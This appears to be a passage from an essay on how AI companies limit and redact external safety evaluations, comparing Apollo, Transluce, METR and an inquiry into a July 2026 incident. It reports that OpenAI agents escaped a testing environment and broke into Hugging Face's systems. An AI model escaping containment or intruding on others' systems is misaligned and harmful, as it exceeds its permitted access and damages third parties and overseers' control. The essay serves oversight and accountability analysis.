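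Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers' intentions, has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, Apollo might establish this from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of misunderstandings and office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can use its employees' statements.

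Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz also says that Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, seems to be doing contract work for OpenAI, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI controls that work, ISO/IEC would call it first-party testing, even though an outside firm does it.

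### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

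Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The plan had allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. They had to answer seven agreed questions, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own report covered the time before and after.

According to METR (2026), the researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The three researchers had six days to review this evidence, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More time might have helped them at least as much as more access.

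OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed from the start to let the researchers publish. Redwood Research says the two sides worked out wording to describe the redactions. Their statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

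| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks | Six days |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Any non-public information |
| What the testers may tell readers | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions; which confirmations OpenAI declined | Which access OpenAI refused; whether restrictions affected the conclusions | Scope and terms; where important information is missing |

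### Can readers tell what was removed?

Anthropic and OpenAI had the same broad right to redact in two of these cases, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, while OpenAI removed little that mattered from the report on Hugging Face. Readers know this only because the testers were allowed to disclose it.

But counting redactions would make the Hugging Face inquiry look more open than it was, because questions that the researchers were not allowed to investigate don't appear as redactions. If Boeing had agreed on seven questions with an outside investigator, they might not have covered its test pilot's slow reaction. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI refuses is therefore as valuable as a statement about redactions. Transluce also plans to describe its working conditions according to a published standard, so that readers can compare them with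 those of other assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that such terms are usually set in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees.

For its work at Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret. Readers can learn that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusion. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

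The chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its right to suppress criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic would presumably have preferred to leave that out. Still, published criticism can't show whether the hidden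 evidence would have justified stronger criticism.

A second evaluator could check this without making anything public. She would sign the same confidentiality agreement, read the complete evidence and state whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary. METR has done part of this job. For a review in March 2026, it received the unredacted version of a risk report that Anthropic had written about one of its models, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the company's reasons for them (METR, 2026). If METR wrote the report itself, someone else would have to check it, much as independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

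Vehicle authorities could adopt the easiest of these practices immediately. For each of ETSC's nine questions, RDW could state whether it has the evidence, whether its conclusion depends on that evidence, and whether it is withholding the answer to protect a trade secret. These statements would not reveal how Tesla's system works.
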